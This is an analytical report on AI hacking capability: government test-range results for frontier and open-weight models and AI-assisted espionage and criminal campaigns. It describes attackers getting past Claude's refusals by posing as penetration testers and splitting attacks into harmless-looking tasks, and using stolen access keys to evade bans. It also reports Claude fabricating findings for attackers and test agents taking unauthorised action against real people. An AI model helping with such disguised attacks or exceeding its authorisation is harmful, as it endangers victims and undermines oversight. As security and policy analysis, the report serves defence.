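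Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 11% to 60% by Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples. For 6 of 10, the interval is 31% to 83%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, with a true success rate near 50%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. These ten attempts alone wouldn't establish that the newer version was better, but its results across many tests suggest that it probably was.

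It is much clearer that Mythos could do something earlier models couldn't, because one complete success shows that an attack is possible even if the success rate is uncertain.

AISI concluded from the April results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself, once someone had given it access. The Last Ones has a route to full control that its designers planted. Nobody defends the network, common security tools are missing, and setting off alarms carries no penalty for the model.

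The lack of a penalty for failure affects how to interpret a 30% success rate. An attacker who can fail without consequence can try again, and five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a network with a competent security team, a noisy first attempt might lead the defenders to shut the attacker out. The same 30% could therefore mean near-certain success against a neglected target and a success rate well below 30% against a well-defended one.

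### The dispute over Mythos

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. Others argued that older or smaller models could find the same flaws. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and concluded that whether Anthropic had exaggerated depends on the skill.

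Epoch AI agreed with Anthropic about exploit writing. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap a little, so Epoch AI's description of Mythos as "much better than GPT-5.5" may be slightly too confident, though its best estimates put Mythos clearly ahead.

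Part of the argument arose from confusion about versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early one that was close to GPT-5.5, while the firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme, received a stronger one in April. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were also so easy that they could not distinguish them. The mix-up over versions supports American officials' request that companies submit models as close to release as possible.

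The sceptics have a stronger case about models' ability to find flaws. One of their examples is a report by the security start-up AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. This example is weakened by the fact that, as noted earlier, a known flaw is easier to find again.

The curl case is more persuasive. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and specialists have audited its code about as heavily as any. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it when Mythos found one new vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools. In this case the earlier tools had actually searched the code, and they left Mythos little to find. But such a heavily checked program is an unusually bad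 place to look for a large improvement, and most software has been checked far less.

However, after Mythos arrived, the 21 organisations whose records Epoch AI examined reported 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Yet Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and companies that spend much more on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an older model. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new models on a fixed budget, which would settle the matter.

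Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. It can check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. These improvements save a lot of work for attackers and for defenders, who otherwise have to check every report by hand.

The absence of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that such models are safe, because less than two months had passed and the public version had safeguards that government testers turn off. It is still evidence against the most alarming predictions, since a model with roughly the skill of early Mythos became generally available and nothing dramatic followed at once.

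### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a chosen reliability, which AISI sets at 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't yet say whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

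The recent absolute estimates are unreliable, and probably too low, for several reasons. Human experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the upper limit of its ability. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep new results comparable with old ones. Without that limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

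The trend itself is more robust. If AISI leaves out any one model, the doubling time before Mythos stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evaluator METR measures general software tasks with a different set of problems, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. AISI thinks the two trends are related. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can't prevent a model from becoming good at hacking just by leaving hacking out of the training plan, and governments can't use developers' intentions to decide which models to test.

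Conclusions about what models can't do have become outdated. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning, and rarely recovered from errors. They had tested models available by the end of January. About two months after their report, AISI published the first complete run through The Last Ones.

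### The models of autumn 2026

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route in for attackers. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

OpenAI's newest models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. These samples are large enough to be informative, since 12 successes in 12 attempts give a 95% interval for the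 true success rate of 76% to 100%.

The headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some reports compared the five hours with the five months spent building the network. Timing human attackers on the same network would give a fairer comparison.

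AISI was most struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. This weakens one of the main objections to the earlier results, that models were only following a route someone had set up for them.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out further caveats from AISI. Zero Energy has automatic security controls, but no security team watching and responding. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after a first break-in. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of skill at moving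 through a secure network than of skill at getting into one from outside.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", with some justification, because the models lacked the internet access that real attackers use all the time. AISI had given agents such access in earlier tests, but some of them took unauthorised action against real people. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest tests after reporting the incident in August and resumed most testing in October under tighter controls. Such precautions may lead tests to understate what attackers could do with a model.

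AISI says its results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking, the company's top level. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, but it does not involve real critical systems.

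*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security-testing company Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion. The model scored 100% on separate challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened". The model's ability to avoid detection barely improved, scoring 52% against 51% for the older model. Zero Energy didn't test this skill because nobody was watching for attacks. Its 12 out of 12 result is therefore probably less worrying for a bank with an alert security team than for a small firm without one.

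Exploit-writing scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, cites a score of 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. If training explains most of the gap, the score on old flaws overstates the danger to fully updated software and is a better guide to the danger to the many organisations that patch slowly. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 898 flaws, but the benchmark's makers estimate that only 60–70% of those flaws allow the required attack. If OpenAI's figure counts all 898, the model succeeded on roughly two thirds of the flaws that allow it.

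AISI ran its tests with OpenAI's hacking safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky, which should catch some of those who keep trying.

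### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

The gap between the skill that testers measure and the skill that users get is much smaller for open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI (2026) reported that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, while its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That put it about four months behind the leading American models in hacking and six months behind overall. Its safeguards allowed it to help write exploits, and users could get round them anyway, as they can with any open-weight model. The weights had been available to download for three weeks by the time CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July.

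AISI reached a similar result. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on puzzles, but on the range The Last Ones it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, putting it nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by about five months on puzzles. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the range results because it has few ranges and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

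The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

The British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model as a service and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20 of them on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it finished in one of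 ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The exploit-writing gap is too large to be explained by chance. A score of 0 out of 41 would be unlikely if the true success rate were above about 9%. However, all 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, so the result may not hold for other targets. Kimi K3 was closer on the range, where its average of 17 steps was about the same as Opus 4.6's, which suggests a lag of about five months.

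The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for the weaker exploit writing. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from its service would contain little about exploits. If that is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow hacking progress in the open models that copy it. But this explanation depends on an unproven accusation, and a company could still teach its model to write exploits by other means.

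The next version narrowed the gap on ranges. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the new ranges. Doing Life is a small company network with real-time antivirus on every machine, and the model starts inside it. In Doing Life Advanced, the machines are patched and the model starts outside the network, with only a vulnerable website to attack. Both ranges still have planted attack routes and no defenders.

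The table shows how often models finished AISI's ranges, with the 95% interval for each true success rate.

| Range | Model | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
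| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Mythos 5 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Zero Energy | Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 | 0–24% |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 0 of 12 | 0–24% |
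| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

There were too few attempts for Kimi's slight lead over Mythos 5 to be meaningful, and the tests could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. AISI also didn't test the new Kimi on writing exploits, where its predecessor was weakest, so "comparable" applies only to attacks on these networks.

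AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it and refused nothing. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, then at three successes in ten, each break-in on Doing Life would cost about $140, still very little compared with a skilled person's wages.

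Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag has stayed within AISI's earlier range. Counting from the publication of the weights, it was about five months or slightly more. What this lag means for ability depends on the speed of progress. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model 4 months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one 7 months behind can handle tasks a little over a third as long. Even when the lag is steady, the difference in ability at a given moment can be large. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every run it completed.

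The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If it is right, defenders have between a few weeks and a year before anyone can download a model that can do what the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

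## Hacking with AI by states and criminals so far

Hackers were using AI agents to break into real organisations months before a model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Less capable models were enough because the hackers gave them small tasks, made the important decisions themselves and mostly attacked weaknesses that should already have been fixed. Almost everything the public knows about these attacks comes from companies that sell AI models or security services.

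### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

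Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got round that by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

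People chose the targets. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then stopped for a person to review the findings and approve the attack. Once inside, it collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems they opened and moved into those. People authorised access to the most sensitive ones. Claude then searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence, and a person decided what to take. It also kept records of everything, which let one operator pick up where another had stopped. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

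Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and people spent two to ten minutes checking its work, or 1–14% of the combined time.

These percentages are easy to misread. Ordinary scanning programs also do far more of the repetitive work in a hack than people do, and the few minutes of human work included the decision to attack. It also isn't clear that the estimate counts the human work of building the system that ran the agents. Unlike a scanner, Claude made judgements, such as which stolen password to try where and which files a spy would want.

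Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group breached between 10% and 17% of its targets, which included major technology companies and government agencies. The campaign shows that AI can do this work, but not how much it helped, because nobody knows how many targets a skilled team without AI would have breached in the same time.

Claude also slowed the attackers by often overstating its findings and sometimes making them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This fits the short time horizon that AISI measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period. Such a model couldn't take over a large network alone, but people who broke the job into short tasks and checked the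 answers could still find it very useful.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, outside analysts stressed that the group's tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the novelty was coordinating them at such volume. Anthropic describes the tools similarly but finds this more worrying, because other attackers can easily copy a group that needs no special software. It has since reported that this method has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, helped by free software that reproduces much of the group's system.

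More seriously, outsiders can't check the account. Anthropic named no victims, gave no evidence for blaming the Chinese state, and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. Its later reports are easier to check.

### What most attackers use AI for

Most hackers ask AI for much more ordinary help. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that AI had made attackers more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software (malware). The May edition added that attackers most often use models as everybody else does, for research and troubleshooting.

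*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to get from one compromised computer to others on the same network (lateral movement).

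AISI's ranges mainly test that last skill, which few real attackers were getting from Claude, at least until March 2026. The danger may have been smaller than the range results suggested, or the tests may have given early warning of a skill attackers hadn't yet learned to use.

Some evidence supports early warning. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share of accounts scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Attackers used Claude less for writing malware and phishing messages and more for exploring accounts and extracting data, which usually means they were already inside a victim's network.

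The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it, and they included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. Anthropic also devised the score itself, which adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage, so an account can score highly without breaking into anything. Some measures barely changed, such as the number of techniques a typical account used, which stayed at 16.

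GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts and some low-risk ones. The researchers conclude that it stood out for how it linked the steps of an attack. This suggests that testing models for a list of separate skills can miss what makes an attacker dangerous.

### State groups in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A group it calls GTG-20006, which it links to the well-known Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, ran one of them. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

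It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used that access to target particular guests, including people connected with Ukraine's government. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. In July, Microsoft had published a report on the method used in the hotel attacks, which gives some independent support to that part of the account.

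The group used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most significantly, AI agents kept the malware hidden by checking whether security products had started to recognise it and, if so, altering it until the products no longer detected it. Spies have always reworked their tools after discovery, but the work used to slow them down. Anthropic argues that AI now lets a capable group make these changes faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory".

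A well-funded Russian group would have spied on Ukraine without AI. AI probably let the group cover more targets with fewer people, which is a real benefit but doesn't amount to making impossible intrusions possible. In several of the most serious cases in the report, people directed every step.

The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 came closer to gaining a new ability. At least two of its members were computing students at a university in Hunan. They had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, and in one month it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It targeted about 50 organisations, taking students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

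It is unclear whether this was a state operation. Anthropic calls it espionage, and the group also collected foreign military documents of the kind an intelligence service would want. But Anthropic reports that all the victims of the group's hands-on break-ins were inside China, which would be strange for a team spying for Beijing. One of the students was looking for a job in offensive hacking, so ambition or practice could explain much of what the group did.

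Google's cases are mostly smaller. The May edition describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group set AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. Malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, probably by Russian hackers, contained long stretches of AI-written code meant only to make the program look innocent. One program checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in force. AI saved the attackers labour, but the flaws and techniques were mostly familiar.

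### Criminals and a lone activist

Criminals have done more visible damage. Anthropic banned several accounts that it believes belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate used automated tools to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The hackers took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology company. They also reached an airline's systems, which held the records of tens of millions of passengers.

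These cases are most striking for their speed. One break-in went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attackers stole credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a similar theft by another criminal who was after money.

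Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins started with a stolen password or key. The hackers used AI to find such credentials in bulk and exploit them quickly, but the victims' underlying mistake was not new. Testing whether a model can write sophisticated exploits would show little about how much it could help with this sort of crime.

Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, have also begun using AI agents. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that one set of attackers targeted an estimated 62 organisations. People approved the agents' steps, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

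The clearest case of AI giving one person the reach of a team is GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist. In spring 2026 the activist attacked 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with older leaks, and put it on the dark web so that anyone could look up a political movement's supporters by name.

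The activist ran the whole month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Some ShinyHunters affiliates also used stolen keys, which they found during break-ins. A main advantage of closed models is that the developer can ban malicious customers. Stolen keys weaken that advantage because the hackers' activity appears to come from legitimate customers.

Some criminals are also trying to gain access to unreleased models. A Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. According to Anthropic, other groups have looked for access through evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Executive Order 14409 depends on such arrangements, so the Congressional Research Service's worry about creating new targets for hackers looks justified. However, none of these attempts is known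 to have involved a government tester.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases provide good evidence that AI makes capable people much more productive, but much less evidence of complete beginners carrying out serious attacks. One of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company, the ShinyHunters group had a record of large thefts, and the activist could build specialised software, even if Claude wrote much of the code.

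Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of these cases. The attackers used the cheaper Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's tighter controls on the strongest models may have worked, or attackers with easy targets may not have needed anything better. If the second explanation is right, a check that covers only the most capable models will miss most of the models that criminals use.

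### Zero-days traced to AI

Using AI to exploit a known flaw mainly endangers organisations that are slow to install updates. Exploiting a zero-day is worse, since there is no update to install.

In the May edition, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed had been developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale against a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password get past two-factor authentication. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered their plan.

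Google's evidence makes it plausible that AI found the flaw but doesn't establish it, so SiliconANGLE goes too far in calling this the first "confirmed" case. Google had the attackers' code but not their conversations with a model, and it doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini. It inferred AI's involvement from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for help with the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners often miss.

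The activist's campaign received less attention but provides better evidence. The activist gained access to websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's sites. Anthropic could see Claude helping to write and correct the exploit, so AI's involvement doesn't have to be inferred from the style of the code. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic doesn't say whether the activist or Claude noticed the flaw first, so AI's part in the discovery is unclear here too.

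| Case | Was the flaw unknown? | Evidence of AI's role | Used on real victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' login bypass (Google, May 2026) | Yes | Style of the code and type of flaw | Planned; Google may have prevented it |
| Activist's WordPress exploit (Anthropic, September 2026) | Previously undocumented | Anthropic's records of Claude's use | Yes, at least four sites |
| GTG-10007's research (Anthropic, September 2026) | Yes, for several flaws | Anthropic's records of Claude's use | Confirmed in the group's laboratory |
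| Automated exploit system (Google, November 2026) | No, updates already existed | System found on an attacker's server | Launched attacks automatically |

Attackers have very probably used an exploit written with AI for a previously undocumented flaw against real victims, but on a small scale. GTG-10007 may have gone further, because it also tried to break into government organisations that used the same kinds of equipment it was studying. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the group used any of the new flaws it had found in those attempts.

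Woodward and Rogoyski, writing a month before Anthropic's report, concluded that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet get them into organisations whose basic security is sound. The WordPress case is a partial exception, because a site's owner could have installed every available update and still been vulnerable. Their conclusion still fits the other break-ins described here well.

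The system in the last row of the table could matter more than any single zero-day. Google's researchers described it in November 2026. It read new security updates for popular web applications, worked out what each update fixed, wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no person took part at any step. Google had not seen an agent do this before, according to *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (Inside IT, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that state and criminal groups are increasingly adopting systems with several agents.

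Exploiting a flaw after its fix is released is easier than finding a new one, because the update shows where to look. It also takes advantage of the weeks that organisations take to install updates, a problem that no test of a model can solve.

### Breaches, ransomware and the speed of attacks

A large increase in successful hacking caused by AI might show up in the overall statistics, but these figures changed a good deal even before AI agents were of much use to hackers. Verizon's 2025 study counted 12,195 confirmed breaches in the year to October 2024 and found ransomware in 44% of them, up from 32% a year earlier. That jump came almost a year before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, so a similar jump in 2026 wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI was responsible.

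The US government's list of security flaws that attackers are known to have used grew by about 245 in 2025, up from fewer than 190 in each of the previous two years. AI could have contributed, but the list doesn't record how attackers made their exploits, and closer monitoring also makes it longer. Most of the 2025 additions came before the strongest hacking models existed.

Verizon's 2026 study can't settle the matter, because its data end about a month after Anthropic found GTG-1002.

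The published cases also look few next to the total number of breaches. GTG-1002, the Russian group, the Chinese students, the activist, the ransomware affiliates and the attacks on AI companies had roughly 230 targets in all. Even if every attack had succeeded, that would be about 2% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 study. But this comparison depends heavily on how one counts victims, because a break-in at a supplier can count as one breach or as many. ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and a breach of another supplier exposed thousands. The published cases also include only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to describe.

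The evidence that AI has affected attacks is stronger for their speed than for their number. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. This finding fits the surge in disclosed flaws that Epoch AI found after Mythos arrived, and the system that turned updates into exploits.

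A rise in known flaws may not mean a rise in attacks, though. In Mosk's study of the firms with early access to Mythos, disclosures of flaws rose but exploitation did not. Those firms are unusually well defended, so the result may not apply to everyone.

By speeding up exploit development, AI would add the most risk for flaws that attackers used to find slow or tedious to exploit, and less for famous flaws that they already rushed to use. For example, an organisation might need 43 days to patch a flaw, the median in Verizon's 2026 study. If attackers used to need 20 days after an update to build an exploit and AI cuts this to one day, the organisation is exposed for 42 days instead of 23, an increase of more than 80%. If attackers already needed only five days, the same cut to one day lengthens the exposure from 38 days to 42, or about 11%.

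These figures don't establish whether AI has increased the number of breaches or ransomware attacks, because an increase of a few per cent would be indistinguishable from normal yearly variation. They do make it unlikely that AI had caused a dramatic overall rise by October 2025. For 2026, the best evidence is that some attackers are working faster and handling more victims at once.

### What threat reports miss and exaggerate

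An AI developer can see what its own model did for an attacker, often in great detail, but may not see what happened to the victim. A security company called in after a break-in can examine the damage but usually has to guess whether AI helped. This is why Anthropic could describe Claude's part in the WordPress exploit, while Google had to rely on code style in its May case. That kind of clue won't last, because attackers can easily delete the comments and the invented scores.

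Each developer also sees only the activity on its own service. Anthropic notes this limit in discussing GTG-1002, then suggests that the campaign probably reflects how attackers use other leading models. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic can't confirm it from Claude's records. Several attackers in the 2026 report combined Claude with other models, so any one developer may have seen only part of an operation. Stolen access keys also make an attacker look like an ordinary customer.

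Careless attackers are probably overrepresented among known cases. Investigators learned about the ransomware affiliates and Google's automated exploit system because the attackers had left their servers open to the internet. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed an internet address and several passwords. A disciplined intelligence service would make fewer such mistakes, so the public may know least about the most capable users of AI.

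Identifying an attacker is uncertain even when the activity is clear. Investigators rely on language, working habits and choice of targets, all of which an attacker can imitate or share with others. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard partly because the evidence was consistent with earlier public reports. If those reports were wrong, Anthropic's report could repeat the error while appearing to confirm it.

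The companies have commercial reasons to sound alarmed. Google sells security services, and Anthropic offers its models to defenders as part of the answer to the attacks it describes. Woodward and Rogoyski count warnings about dangerous models among the announcements that heavily indebted AI companies use to compete for attention and money. These motives are a good reason to discount phrases such as "fundamental shift", but a weaker reason to doubt the basic facts, because a company gains little from inventing a story in which its own product was used to spy on governments. Developers also benefit when their safeguards look effective. Anthropic's statement that it found no hacking with its strongest models reflects well on the company, and its accuracy depends on how well Anthropic can detect such hacking.

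Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem with this evidence than fabrication. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. They help show what attackers can do with AI but are a poor guide to how often attackers do it.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence. An attacker who runs one on private machines leaves no record with a developer, so investigators can learn of AI's role only if the attacker leaves traces on a victim's systems or loses control of a server. When the best open models were far behind closed ones, serious attackers had a reason to use closed services, even though developers could catch them there. They now have much less reason to take that risk, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. If developers report less misuse, it could therefore be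 because attackers have moved to models that nobody monitors.

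## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

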